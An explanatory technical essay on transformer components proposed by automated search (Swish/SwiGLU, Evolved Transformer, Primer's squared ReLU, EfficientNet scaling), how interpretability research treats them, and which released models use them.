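# Components found by automated search in mainstream transformers, and how interpretability research dealt with them

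## What a transformer layer computes and what it means to interpret one

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Every block of a transformer passes numbers through a fixed function, called the activation function. Many current models use Swish, x times sigmoid(βx), which was selected by an automated search. *Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) describes the search, in which a program at Google Brain built candidate functions from simple formulas, trained a small image classifier with each, and ranked them by accuracy.

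In language models, Swish mostly appears inside SwiGLU, a layer design in which each unit multiplies two numbers. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design and gives Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. People designed the gate, and the search contributed the curve, though people had already worked on a version of that too. With β fixed at 1, Swish is the same function as SiLU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried alongside a curve of their own in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016). Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya then proposed it for networks that play Tetris and Atari games in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), some months before the Google paper. "Search-found" therefore means that a search over many candidates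 proposed the component and that people then selected and published it, which is a weaker claim than that a machine invented it.

Two questions about such components are whether anyone came to understand why they help and whether they made trained models harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people know about how they do it. The gap usually concerns the learned weights, because people design the architecture themselves. A component found by automated search extends the gap slightly to the architecture, because the search produces a design and a score but no explanation for either.

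### The transformer block

A transformer turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and then adjusts that vector in a series of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Researchers usually say that a layer "reads" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector to it.

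A block has two parts. With x for one token's vector, and leaving out the rescaling that models apply along the way:

x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

Attention moves information from one token to another. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point, and a softmax turns those scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the values and output matrix determine what gets copied. Several heads do this in parallel, and their results add up. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021)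 adds a component found by automated search, a depthwise convolution after the query, key and value steps. It mixes each query, key and value with its counterparts at the two preceding tokens, separately for each channel.

The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, works on one token's vector at a time and contains the activation function. It has long been the harder half of the block to interpret. Elhage and colleagues left feed-forward layers out of the small models they analyzed, reported much less success in understanding these layers, and called this a major weakness of their work.

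The activation function also explains why people look for meaning in single hidden units of a feed-forward layer. It acts on each unit separately, so rotating the units' values beforehand would in general change the result. By contrast, one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status.

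### Ungated and gated layers

The ungated feed-forward layer is

FFN(x) = W_out f(W_in x)

W_in maps the token's vector x to a longer vector of hidden values, f is the activation function, and W_out maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one hidden value together with its weights. Neuron i reads along the direction w_in,i, its row of W_in, and writes along the direction w_out,i, its column of W_out. The layer's output is the sum of f(w_in,i · x) w_out,i over all neurons.

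The gated layer takes two readings and multiplies them:

FFN(x) = W_out [f(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x)]

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also write this layer neuron by neuron, with neuron i contributing f(w_gate,i · x)(w_in,i · x) times its out vector. They call the in vector "up" and the out vector "down", as much released code does. If the gate reading is 2 and the in reading is 3, then with Swish on the gate the neuron's activation is 1.762 × 3, or about 5.3. If the in reading is −3, the activation is about −5.3. An ungated Swish neuron's activation cannot fall below about −0.28, whereas a gated neuron can add a large positive or negative multiple of its out vector, so the signs of the two readings matter.

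The gate adds a third matrix. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested gated layers in a transformer whose stream has 768 dimensions, and cut their hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. Both versions then have 4,718,592 weights per layer (2 × 768 × 3,072 and 3 × 768 × 2,048). Designers of later models usually make a similar cut, though they often round the width or choose a different total number of weights. A gated model therefore has fewer neurons to interpret than an ungated model of the same size, but each neuron has three weight vectors instead of two.

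The gated layers are named after the activation function on the gate: ReGLU uses ReLU, GeGLU uses GELU, and SwiGLU uses Swish. Shazeer credits the original gated linear unit, which has a sigmoid on the gate, to Dauphin and colleagues in 2016. He also tested a "bilinear" layer with no activation function, where the multiplication is the only nonlinearity.

### The four curves

| Curve | Formula | At −1 | At 0 | At 2 |
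|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GELU | x Φ(x) | −0.159 | 0 | 1.954 |
| Swish with β = 1 (SiLU) | x sigmoid(x) | −0.269 | 0 | 1.762 |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, x)² | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Here sigmoid(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. Hendrycks and Gimpel motivated GELU as the average result of multiplying a neuron's input x by 1 with probability Φ(x) and by 0 otherwise, which is x Φ(x).

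Swish looks much the same on a graph. At β = 0 it is the straight line x/2, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. Like GELU, it dips below zero for negative inputs, then climbs back towards zero as they become more negative. With β = 1, the lowest point is about −0.28, near an input of −1.28. A Swish neuron therefore contributes a little even when its input is negative, whereas a ReLU neuron contributes nothing, so anyone who wants to count active Swish neurons must choose a threshold.

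Squared ReLU, the other main product of the Primer search, outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, as ReLU does, but grows much faster for positive ones. So and colleagues note that ReGLU with identical gate and input weights computes max(0, w·x) times w·x, which is squared ReLU. A squared ReLU layer is therefore in effect a gated layer that doesn't need a third weight matrix.

### Architecture search

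Architecture search automates network design. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide it into a search space (the designs the program may propose), a search strategy (the rule for choosing what to try next) and a way of estimating performance without fully training every candidate. The aim is to find the design a with the lowest validation loss L_val(w*(a), a), where w*(a) is the design's trained weights. Search spaces range from a few thousand designs to more than 10²⁰. People still shape the outcome by defining the space. A narrow space built from parts known to work is quick to search but unlikely to contain anything new. White and colleagues class the choice of activation function as hyperparameter tuning and reserve "architecture search" for the network's wiring. The Swish search used the same loop of proposing, briefly training and scoring candidates,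 but it varied formulas instead of wiring, so it is architecture search only in a looser sense.

### Three levels of interpretation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internals to work out how it produces its outputs. Elhage and colleagues compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers work at three levels, and the design of the feed-forward layer matters differently at each.

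The oldest practice is interpreting single neurons. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, collects the passages on which one neuron is most active and looks for a pattern. Barez and colleagues recount that people did this by hand around 2015 with recurrent networks, the transformer's predecessors, and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. A researcher can also use the weights, comparing a neuron's out vector with the model's output vocabulary to see which words the neuron promotes. Both methods fail on many neurons because those neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity.

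Gating may also make neurons harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues found neurons in gated models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families whose activation tracked whether an answer was correct, but the words that the best of these neurons promoted had no visible connection with truth. They suggest the gate as one possible reason. They also note that roughly half of the neurons' output vectors in the older, ungated GPT-2 matched no identifiable concept, so the mismatch may not be due to gating. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

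At the next level, researchers interpret directions instead of single neurons. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that features more plausibly exist as patterns across many neurons ("superposition") than in any one of them. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a network's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. As *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, its middle layer is far wider than the layers it is used to study, unlike the narrow middle layer of an ordinary autoencoder, and a training penalty keeps most of its units inactive at any moment.

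A transcoder is a sparse model of the same shape that learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. Researchers then put it in the layer's place and analyse the substitute. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), T(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and train it to minimise ‖FFN(x) − T(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The squared term rewards a faithful copy, the other term rewards having few active entries in z, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. Put x in place of FFN(x) and the same recipe trains a sparse autoencoder on the layer's input. The transcoder is itself an ungated ReLU layer, only much wider, so applying one to a SwiGLU model means asking an ungated layer to imitate a gated one.

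Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, both trained on one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model. They shuffled the features and inspected the text that activated each most strongly, without knowing which tool the feature came from. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's, which is no real difference at that sample size. In such results, "interpretable" generally means, as here, that a person looked at the top examples and recognised a pattern.

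A recognisable feature may still play no part in the model's answer, so the last level of interpretation traces causes. The aim is to find a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. The basic tool is patching, which overwrites one internal value with the value from a different input to see whether the output changes. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate its limits with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one sentence may show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether the Polish feature always has that effect. When transcoders replace the feed-forward layers, the direct contribution of one feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of what the earlier feature writes and what the later one reads. This dot product depends only on the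 weights, so it is the same for every input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer variant that learns to predict contributions to the outputs of all downstream feed-forward layers together.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), however, relays researcher Chris Olah's warning that a transcoder may predict a layer's output accurately without using the same internal mechanism. This matters particularly for gated layers. Researchers who read neurons have to deal with the gate and the activation function directly, while those who patch can mostly ignore them. A transcoder hides both, and its accurate predictions are no evidence of how the original layer used them.

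### Three tests of understanding

People can understand a component in one sense and not in another. Three tests keep the senses apart.

The test is whether people can state what the component computes. This means describing what trained neurons do with it, specifically enough to check the description against a neuron nobody has looked at yet. The formula alone, such as x sigmoid(x), is not enough, since everyone can write it down.

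Shazeer did not try to explain why SwiGLU and its relatives help, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. An adequate explanation has to name a property of the component that produces the gain, and removing that property should shrink the gain. Elfwing and colleagues offered a candidate explanation for SiLU before Google's automated search. The slope of SiLU is zero at the bottom of the dip in its curve, and they argued that this point acts as a "soft floor" that discourages large weights.

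A good explanation of why SiLU helps should also let people predict when it will not. Barez and colleagues report a growing demand that interpretability produce falsifiable claims, and the same demand is fair here, because an explanation that fits only the successes is hard to tell from a story. The Tetris experiments of Elfwing and colleagues provide a test case. In networks with one hidden layer and hand-made inputs, SiLU beat ReLU by an average score of 214 to 191 over ten runs each, a significant difference. In deeper networks that took the raw board as input, the scores were 217 and 215 over five runs each, and the difference was not significant. The two set-ups differed in depth, inputs and learning rate, and the soft-floor account doesn't indicate which of these should have erased the advantage.

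## What the searches tried, what they found and what people kept

Between 2017 and 2021, Google researchers published four automated searches whose results others adopted. One varied the activation function, two varied the transformer block, and one varied an image network and the proportions for enlarging it. In all four, the researchers chose which parts the search could use, how to score candidates and which result to keep, so a reader has to separate what the program returned from what the researchers did with it.

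### The activation function search

The 2017 search built its candidates from the template b(u₁(x), u₂(x)), where u₁ and u₂ each transform one number and b combines the two results. *Swish* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017), an earlier version of *Searching for Activation Functions*, lists sigmoid(x), √x, exp(−x²) and cos(x) among the options for u, and multiplication, addition, maximum and minimum among the options for b. The function Swish, x times sigmoid(x), is one of the simplest candidates. Longer formulas chain several such units, and the later version of the paper reports around 10¹² candidates in the largest search spaces. The program tried every formula in the small spaces. In the large ones, a recurrent network called the "controller" proposed formulas piece by piece, and reinforcement learning trained it to propose formulas that scored well.

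The program scored each formula by putting it in place of ReLU in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and training the network for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The scoring involved no text and no transformer. Swish and its variants scored best, followed by ReLU and its variants, and complicated formulas did worse than simple ones.

The odder runners-up include cos(x) − x, a falling line with ripples, and max(x, tanh(x)). Ramachandran and colleagues dropped both because neither did as well as Swish on other networks. The second formula equals x for positive inputs and tanh(x) for negative ones, so it levels off at −1, much like ELU, a curve that people designed by hand in 2015. *Searching for Activation Functions* also names max(x, sigmoid(x)) as a close rival, but Ramachandran and colleagues again chose Swish.

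The two versions of the paper differ on where Swish came from. *Searching for Activation Functions* presents it as the best discovery of the search. *Swish* mentions the search only in a footnote, as a step taken "to further validate the quality of Swish". Its main text traces the design to the LSTM, an older recurrent network that uses sigmoids to control how much of a signal passes through. Swish simplifies that idea by using one number as both the signal and its own gate. It is unclear from the published record whether someone wrote the formula down before the program ranked it first. Either way, the search is evidence that Swish scores well against many other candidates.

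The paper then tested Swish on larger networks. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-164, a much deeper relative of the network used in the search, classified 93.8% of test images correctly with ReLU and 94.7% with Swish (medians of five runs). The later version of the paper gives 94.5% for Swish with an adjustable β. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that was already several years old, reached 94.6%, so most of this gain was not specific to Swish. Swish beat ReLU only slightly in one other network design (95.5% against 95.3%) and tied with it in another (94.8%).

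On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, Swish's improvement over ReLU ranged from 0.1 points in a network called Inception-v4 to 2.2 points in MobileNet, which is small enough for phones. Swish beat ReLU on all nine models in the paper. It beat PReLU, a ReLU with a trainable slope for negative inputs, on six and tied on the other three.

One of the nine was a 12-layer transformer that translated English into German, with Swish in its ordinary, ungated feed-forward layers. Ramachandran and colleagues scored its translations with BLEU, which measures their overlap with human translations, out of 100. Swish raised the score from 27.8 to 28.0 on the 2014 test set and from 33.3 to 34.0 on the 2016 set. Softplus, which had nearly matched Swish on CIFAR-10, scored 4.4 points below it on the 2014 set. A ranking based on small photographs is therefore weak evidence of how a function will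 perform in a transformer, and only this separate test showed that Swish worked in one.

Ramachandran and colleagues suggested that several properties of Swish's curve might help, such as its smoothness and its dip below zero, but they said it was difficult to prove why one activation function beats another. They did find evidence against a common explanation of ReLU's success, which is that its slope of exactly 1 for positive inputs keeps the training signal from fading on its way back through many layers. Swish has a slope below 1 for inputs under about 1.25, yet in networks without residual connections, trained on handwritten digits, it did about as well as ReLU up to 40 layers and much better between 40 and 50.

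### Who had SiLU first

Hendrycks and Gimpel's version of SiLU, from the year before the Google paper, follows from their reasoning about GELU. If the random draw in GELU's definition comes from the logistic distribution instead of the normal one, it falls below x with probability sigmoid(x), and multiplying x by this probability gives SiLU. In *Swish*, Ramachandran and colleagues nevertheless called the function novel and cited neither this work nor the later paper by Elfwing and colleagues. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, they acknowledged that Swish with β = 1 is the unit that Elfwing and colleagues proposed.

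The remaining new element was β, which made little difference. *Swish* leaves it out of its main formula. When a mobile image network learned a separate β for each channel, three runs scored 74.9%, 74.9% and 75.2%, against 74.6%, 74.7% and 74.7% for the version without β. On MobileNet, both versions reached 74.2%.

The Google work mostly contributed evidence for SiLU. The researchers believed they were the first to compare such functions across several demanding datasets, and their search had compared SiLU with many more alternatives than anyone would try by hand.

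### The Evolved Transformer

An activation function is one component of an existing block design. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used a program to rearrange the block itself. The work used the original transformer for translation, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation.

The program assembled each encoder layer from six small units and each decoder layer from eight. A unit takes two earlier results, puts each through its own normalization, layer and activation function, and combines the outputs. Each design is a list of 156 settings, eleven for each of the 14 units and two for how often the layers repeat. These settings allow 7.30 × 10¹¹⁵ designs before some added restrictions. The researchers chose six and eight units so that the exact Transformer would be one of the possible designs.

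The search imitated evolution. It kept a population of 100 designs, drew 30 at random and took the best as a parent. It made a child by changing each of the parent's settings with a probability of 2.5%, or about four settings per child, then trained the child and added it to the population in place of a weak member. It scored each design by its perplexity on held-out English–German sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

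Training a single Transformer fully on this task took ten hours on one TPU v2, a Google accelerator chip. So and colleagues looked for a smaller task that would predict the outcome but could not find one. They therefore put the Transformer into the starting population, so that the search began near a design known to work, and stopped weak candidates early with a method they called Progressive Dynamic Hurdles. Each new candidate trains briefly and is scored. After a set number of candidates, the program uses the population's mean score as a hurdle. Later candidates that clear it train for longer and are scored again, and the program eventually sets a higher hurdle for them. This method can discard a design that learns slowly but would finish well, a risk So and colleagues accepted.

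They tested both measures by running each of six set-ups three times with roughly equal computing budgets, and then training the best design from every run in full:

| Starting population | Training steps per candidate | Candidates | Perplexity of best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Hurdles, up to 180,000 | 6,000 | 4.50 ± 0.01 |
| Random designs | Hurdles, up to 180,000 | 6,000 | 5.23 ± 0.19 |
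| Transformer | 15,000 | 29,714 | 4.57 ± 0.01 |
| Transformer | 30,000 | 14,857 | 4.53 ± 0.07 |
| Transformer | 180,000 | 2,477 | 4.58 ± 0.05 |
| Transformer | 300,000 | 1,486 | 4.61 ± 0.02 |

The unmodified Transformer scored 4.75 in the same setting. Every search that started from it found a better model, while the searches that started from random designs ended up with worse ones, even though their search space also contained the Transformer. The hurdles made much less difference than the starting point. Three runs that instead stopped every candidate at 30,000 steps averaged 4.53. One of them produced a better model than any run with hurdles, but their results varied more.

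The main search ran on 270 chips and tried 15,000 designs, of which more than 13,000 fell short of the first performance threshold. It used 979 million training steps, while fully evaluating every design would have taken 3.6 billion. The best 20 designs were then trained to the end, and the one with the lowest perplexity became the Evolved Transformer.

The Evolved Transformer's upper half is almost the same as the Transformer's. The changes are in the lower half, where *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (So, 2019) identifies the branched convolutions as the most interesting feature. The input runs through two separate convolutional layers, which compute each token's new values from a window of neighbouring tokens, and the network adds the two results. The search found this pattern independently in the encoder and the decoder. Several of the convolutions are depthwise separable,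 meaning they mix tokens within each channel before mixing the channels, and their windows span 7 to 11 tokens.

The design also contains a gated linear unit and Swish activations, a year before Shazeer combined gating with Swish in SwiGLU, but this was not an early discovery of SwiGLU. *Primer* explains that the 2019 search space included the gated linear unit as a ready-made option that the program could place but not alter. The program placed one in the encoder before the attention step and left the later feed-forward layer ungated.

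The Evolved Transformer consistently beat the Transformer on English–German translation, but by less as the models grew. With about 7 million parameters it scored 22.0 BLEU against the Transformer's 21.3. At the standard size of just over 60 million the scores were 28.2 and 27.7, and at the largest size 29.0 and 28.8. An Evolved Transformer with 131 million parameters reached 28.9, slightly above a Transformer with 210 million, and the paper's claim of equal quality with 37.6% fewer parameters is based on this comparison. The design also improved results on tasks that the search had not used. It gained 0.6 BLEU on both English–French and English–Czech at the standard size, and lowered perplexity in language modelling from 30.44 to 28.60. The paper's record of 29.8 BLEU on English–German was 0.1 above the previous best and came from the run with the best validation score out of three.

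The search became known for its expense. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) gives a cost of up to $150,000, citing work from 2019. The paper's own method, DARTSformer, cost about $1,250 per run because it avoids training many candidates from scratch, and it did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs. If the original search's candidates trained as fast as the Transformer, their 979 million steps took about 32,600 chip-hours, so the $150,000 estimate implies a price of about $4.60 per chip-hour. The estimate is an upper bound on the computing cost at that price and does not show what Google spent.

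### Primer

Two weaknesses of the search that produced the Evolved Transformer shaped the next one. It could only arrange ready-made parts, and its scoring didn't include how long each training step took. With the same number of parameters, the Evolved Transformer is deeper than the original Transformer and slower per step. So and colleagues later trained both at 110 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. After a million steps each, the Evolved Transformer was ahead, with a perplexity of 19.37 against 19.82. But in the time the Transformer took to complete 525,000 steps, the Evolved Transformer completed only 351,000 and was slightly behind, at 20.79 against 20.61.

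For *Primer*, So and colleagues had the search write the block as a list of instructions drawn from 39 basic operations, such as adding, squaring, taking a maximum and multiplying matrices. Attention and ReLU were not among them, so programs had to build both from these operations. A mutation could insert, delete or swap instructions, or change their inputs and constants. Apart from resizing layers, the earlier search space could not express any of the changes that this search found.

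Most programs in such a space are broken. Among random programs as long as the Transformer's, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The population therefore started as copies of the Transformer, divided into subprograms for components such as self-attention, ReLU and layer normalization.

The score was again perplexity, this time on LM1B, a standard billion-word language-modelling dataset, but with a fixed amount of computing instead of a fixed number of steps. The target was the quality that a model reaches after 24 hours on a TPU v2. Under this rule, a change that doubles the time per step still helps if it triples what the model learns per step. The search trained each candidate for at most seven hours, by which time an ordinary Transformer is already close to its final perplexity, and stopped candidates earlier if they failed checks that only the better half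 passed. The average candidate therefore took 1.1 hours. The search tried about 25,000 programs, using some 27,500 chip-hours in all, and the researchers retrained the top 100 to choose the winner.

The winning program runs to 55 numbered lines, where the Transformer takes 39. So and colleagues went through its changes one at a time:

| Change in the winning program | Effect | In Primer-EZ |
|---|---|---|
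| Squared ReLU | Helped in every test | Yes |
| Depthwise convolutions after queries, keys and values | Helped in every test | Yes |
| Feed-forward layer 12 times as wide as a narrower stream | Large gain at 35 million parameters, less in bigger models | No |
| Second normalization moved after the feed-forward layer | Helped in some cases | No |
| x(x − μ) in place of (x − μ)² in normalization | Not always effective | No |
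| Queries computed from the keys through a shared set of weights | Usually hurt | No |
| Learned multipliers after the attention softmax | Lowered perplexity, but only for text of fixed length | No |
| Hidden states multiplied by −1.12 | None | No |

The value −1.12 could easily be an accident of the search, which altered constants by multiplying them by a random power of ten and adding random noise. A learned matrix next to the multiplication can also absorb a constant factor, which fits the finding that the change made no difference.

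The altered normalization is stranger still, because it isn't an alteration. Layer normalization subtracts the mean μ of a token's vector from every entry and divides by the square root of the average of (x − μ)². The winning program averages x(x − μ) instead. The two averages are always equal:

mean[x(x − μ)] − mean[(x − μ)²] = mean[μ(x − μ)] = 0

The last step holds because deviations from a mean average to zero. Take the entries 1, 2 and 6, whose mean is 3. The program's version gives −2, −2 and 18, the usual one gives 4, 1 and 9, and both sum to 14. The change has no effect in exact arithmetic, so any measured benefit or harm must come from rounding error or chance variation between runs. A small difference between two other designs could also be due to chance if it was measured over only a few runs.

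The shared query and key weights show a different problem. The search scored whole programs, so a harmful change could survive if it came with helpful ones. Nobody could have told from the winning program's score which of its parts improved the result.

The Primer paper tested each change by adding it alone to an ordinary Transformer and by removing it alone from the full Primer, both in Tensor2Tensor, the codebase where the search had run, and in T5. Three changes helped every time: the wide feed-forward layer, the convolutions and squared ReLU. The paper set the wide layer aside because its advantage faded as models grew, and named a Transformer with the other two changes Primer-EZ.

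Primer-EZ performed about as well as the full Primer. Speedup here means the factor by which a design cut the computing needed to match a fully trained Transformer. On the search task, Primer-EZ scored 2.34 and Primer 2.12 in Tensor2Tensor on TPUs, and in T5 they scored 1.75 and 1.72. On GPUs, the full Primer was slightly ahead, 2.13 to 2.03. Dropping six of the eight changes in the table therefore sacrificed little or no speedup on this task.

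Both surviving changes were easy for the search to reach. Squaring was one of the available operations, and inserting one instruction turns ReLU into squared ReLU. Swish would have taken at least two changes to the program, so this search settling on squared ReLU is only weak evidence against Swish. Depthwise convolutions were also available, in widths of 3, 7, 15 and 31 tokens, because the researchers had added them to the operations that the Transformer needs. When they replaced the three-token window with wider ones, the results were no better and in several cases worse.

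Primer's best-known numbers come from the larger experiments. With 537 million parameters on C4, the original T5 design took 15,700 TPU v3 chip-hours to reach a perplexity of 13.25, and Primer took 3,800, which So and colleagues report as a 4.2-fold reduction. They also built a stronger baseline with a simpler normalization and SwiGLU, which uses the activation function from the 2017 search. Primer matched that baseline's final perplexity of 12.69 in 8,300 chip-hours, about half the baseline's 16,500.

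The ratio depends heavily on where the comparison stops. The stronger baseline reached 13.25 in 4,600 hours, so at that level of quality Primer's advantage over it was only about 1.2 times, and most of the 4.2-fold advantage was available to anyone who updated T5 with existing parts. The Primer paper warns that training the baseline for longer than necessary can inflate such ratios, because the baseline's progress flattens out, so the experiment copied T5's published training schedule.

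In a GPT-3-like set-up with 1.9 billion parameters, Primer reached the Transformer's perplexity of 14.3 with a third of the computing. With equal computing, it did better on 15 of 27 language tasks, worse on 2 and about the same on 10. The team calculated that this one training run saved more than nine times the computing used by the search. The gains were smaller outside the setting of the search. In an encoder–decoder model trained to fill in missing words, a decoder with the two Primer-EZ changes was hardly better than the stronger baseline, with a log perplexity of 1.787 against 1.792 in a single run. All of these figures come from the team that ran the search, not from independent retests of its parts.

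### EfficientNet's scaling rule

EfficientNet, a family of image networks that Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le published in 2019, is best known for its rule for enlarging a network. An automated search produced the smallest member of the family. Tan and Le then kept that design fixed and looked for the best way to use additional computing on it. They could add layers, widen the layers with more channels, or use higher-resolution images, and a small grid search found the proportions in which to do all three. Each step up in size multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and resolution by 1.15.

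Depth counts once towards the cost, because twice as many layers take twice the work. Width counts twice, since a wider layer has more input channels and more output channels, and resolution counts twice because an image grows in both directions. One step therefore multiplies the computing by

1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.2 × 1.21 × 1.3225 ≈ 1.92

or a little less than double. Two steps give 1.44 times the depth, 1.21 times the width and about 1.32 times the resolution, for about 3.7 times the computing. Tan and Le chose the target of roughly doubling, and they also chose to reuse the ratios at every size instead of searching again on larger networks, which would have been far more expensive.

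The rule applies to convolutional image networks and is not a transformer component. A language model has no image resolution to scale, so the three ratios cannot apply unchanged.

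## Which search-found parts are in released models

Swish is the most widely used component found by these searches, because it is part of SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* calls gated layers, and SwiGLU in particular, the default feed-forward design of modern language models. Squared ReLU is rarer, and NVIDIA is its most prominent user. Short convolutions like Primer's are now common in models that replace most of their attention with recurrent layers, though they may not have come from Primer. The Evolved Transformer was used in one well-known chatbot but has had no prominent use since.

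### SwiGLU and GeGLU

Google's PaLM (2022) and Meta's first Llama (2023) were early adopters of SwiGLU. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) names both, along with Alibaba's Qwen. For more recent models, *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites the reports on Qwen3, GLM and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model family. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, adds DeepSeek and Mistral. The test models in *ArchSpace* (2026) follow the Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 designs, and all use SwiGLU.

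Such second-hand lists contain mistakes. Li and colleagues also cite a paper on NVIDIA's Nemotron models as an example of SwiGLU, but according to NVIDIA's own reports the models use squared ReLU. Raschka lists Google's Gemma under GELU and suggests that a GELU model probably kept the older, ungated layer. But Gemma's layer has a gate, which makes it GeGLU, and Liu and colleagues studied its neurons as gated.

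A major model family can therefore do without Swish. Raschka considers the choice between SiLU and GELU mostly an engineering preference, because SiLU takes slightly less compute and the difference in quality is usually small. He thinks the move from ungated to gated layers mattered more, which would make Swish, the part found by search, the less important half of SwiGLU.

Many of the newest models are mixtures of experts. They replace the feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In a SwiGLU model, each expert is a SwiGLU layer. Designers still adjust the functions around SwiGLU. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) scores experts with the square root of softplus, where DeepSeek-V3 used a sigmoid. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek also clamp SwiGLU to keep activations from growing too large in training.

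### Where SwiGLU came from

Dauphin, Fan, Auli and Grangier designed the gate for convolutional language models. If a is the gate reading and b the in reading, their neuron computes sigmoid(a) · b. Putting Swish in place of the sigmoid gives

a · sigmoid(a) · b

so a SwiGLU neuron is the original gated unit multiplied once more by its gate reading. For a = 2 and b = 3, the original unit gives 2.64 and SwiGLU gives 5.28. A sigmoid gate can only pass on some fraction of b. A Swish gate can also amplify b, or weakly reverse its sign when a is negative.

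Shazeer combined Swish with a gate in 2020, when he tried several activation functions on the same gate. He used the name Swish, which the search paper had coined, so he probably learned of the function through the search. But modern transformers typically fix Swish's β parameter at 1, as Li and colleagues note, which makes it identical to SiLU, a function published before the search. Li and colleagues propose making β adjustable again, so that it depends on how strongly the router favours an expert, but they have tried this only on research models of up to 4.5 billion parameters.

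Later papers give the search little credit. Ge and colleagues trace SwiGLU to Dauphin and Shazeer and cite neither the search nor the earlier papers on SiLU. Li and colleagues cite the same two authors for SwiGLU and mention the search in a footnote about β.

### Squared ReLU

By 2024, NVIDIA was using squared ReLU in the 340-billion-parameter model described in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). *Nemotron-H* (2025) and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) both explicitly credit the function to So and colleagues, who ran the Primer search. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses it in a mixture of experts, whose router picks 6 of 128 experts for each token. *Training nGPT* (2026) lists squared ReLU as the activation for the Nemotron 3 architecture in general. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest model in that family, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for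 each token.

NVIDIA's latest models almost certainly keep squared ReLU too. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA started both models from trained Nemotron 3 weights. Those weights had adapted to squared ReLU, so changing the activation function would have undone much of their training.

The layers are ungated, as in Primer. A comparison model in the Nemotron-H report, Nemotron-T-8B, makes this easy to check. It has 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 dimensions and 21,504 neurons per layer. With two matrices per layer, the feed-forward weights number

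32 × 2 × 4,096 × 21,504 ≈ 5.6 billion

A third matrix for a gate would bring the parameter count to about 8.5 billion, more than the whole model is supposed to have. The Nemotron 3.5 report likewise mentions only an up and a down matrix for each expert.

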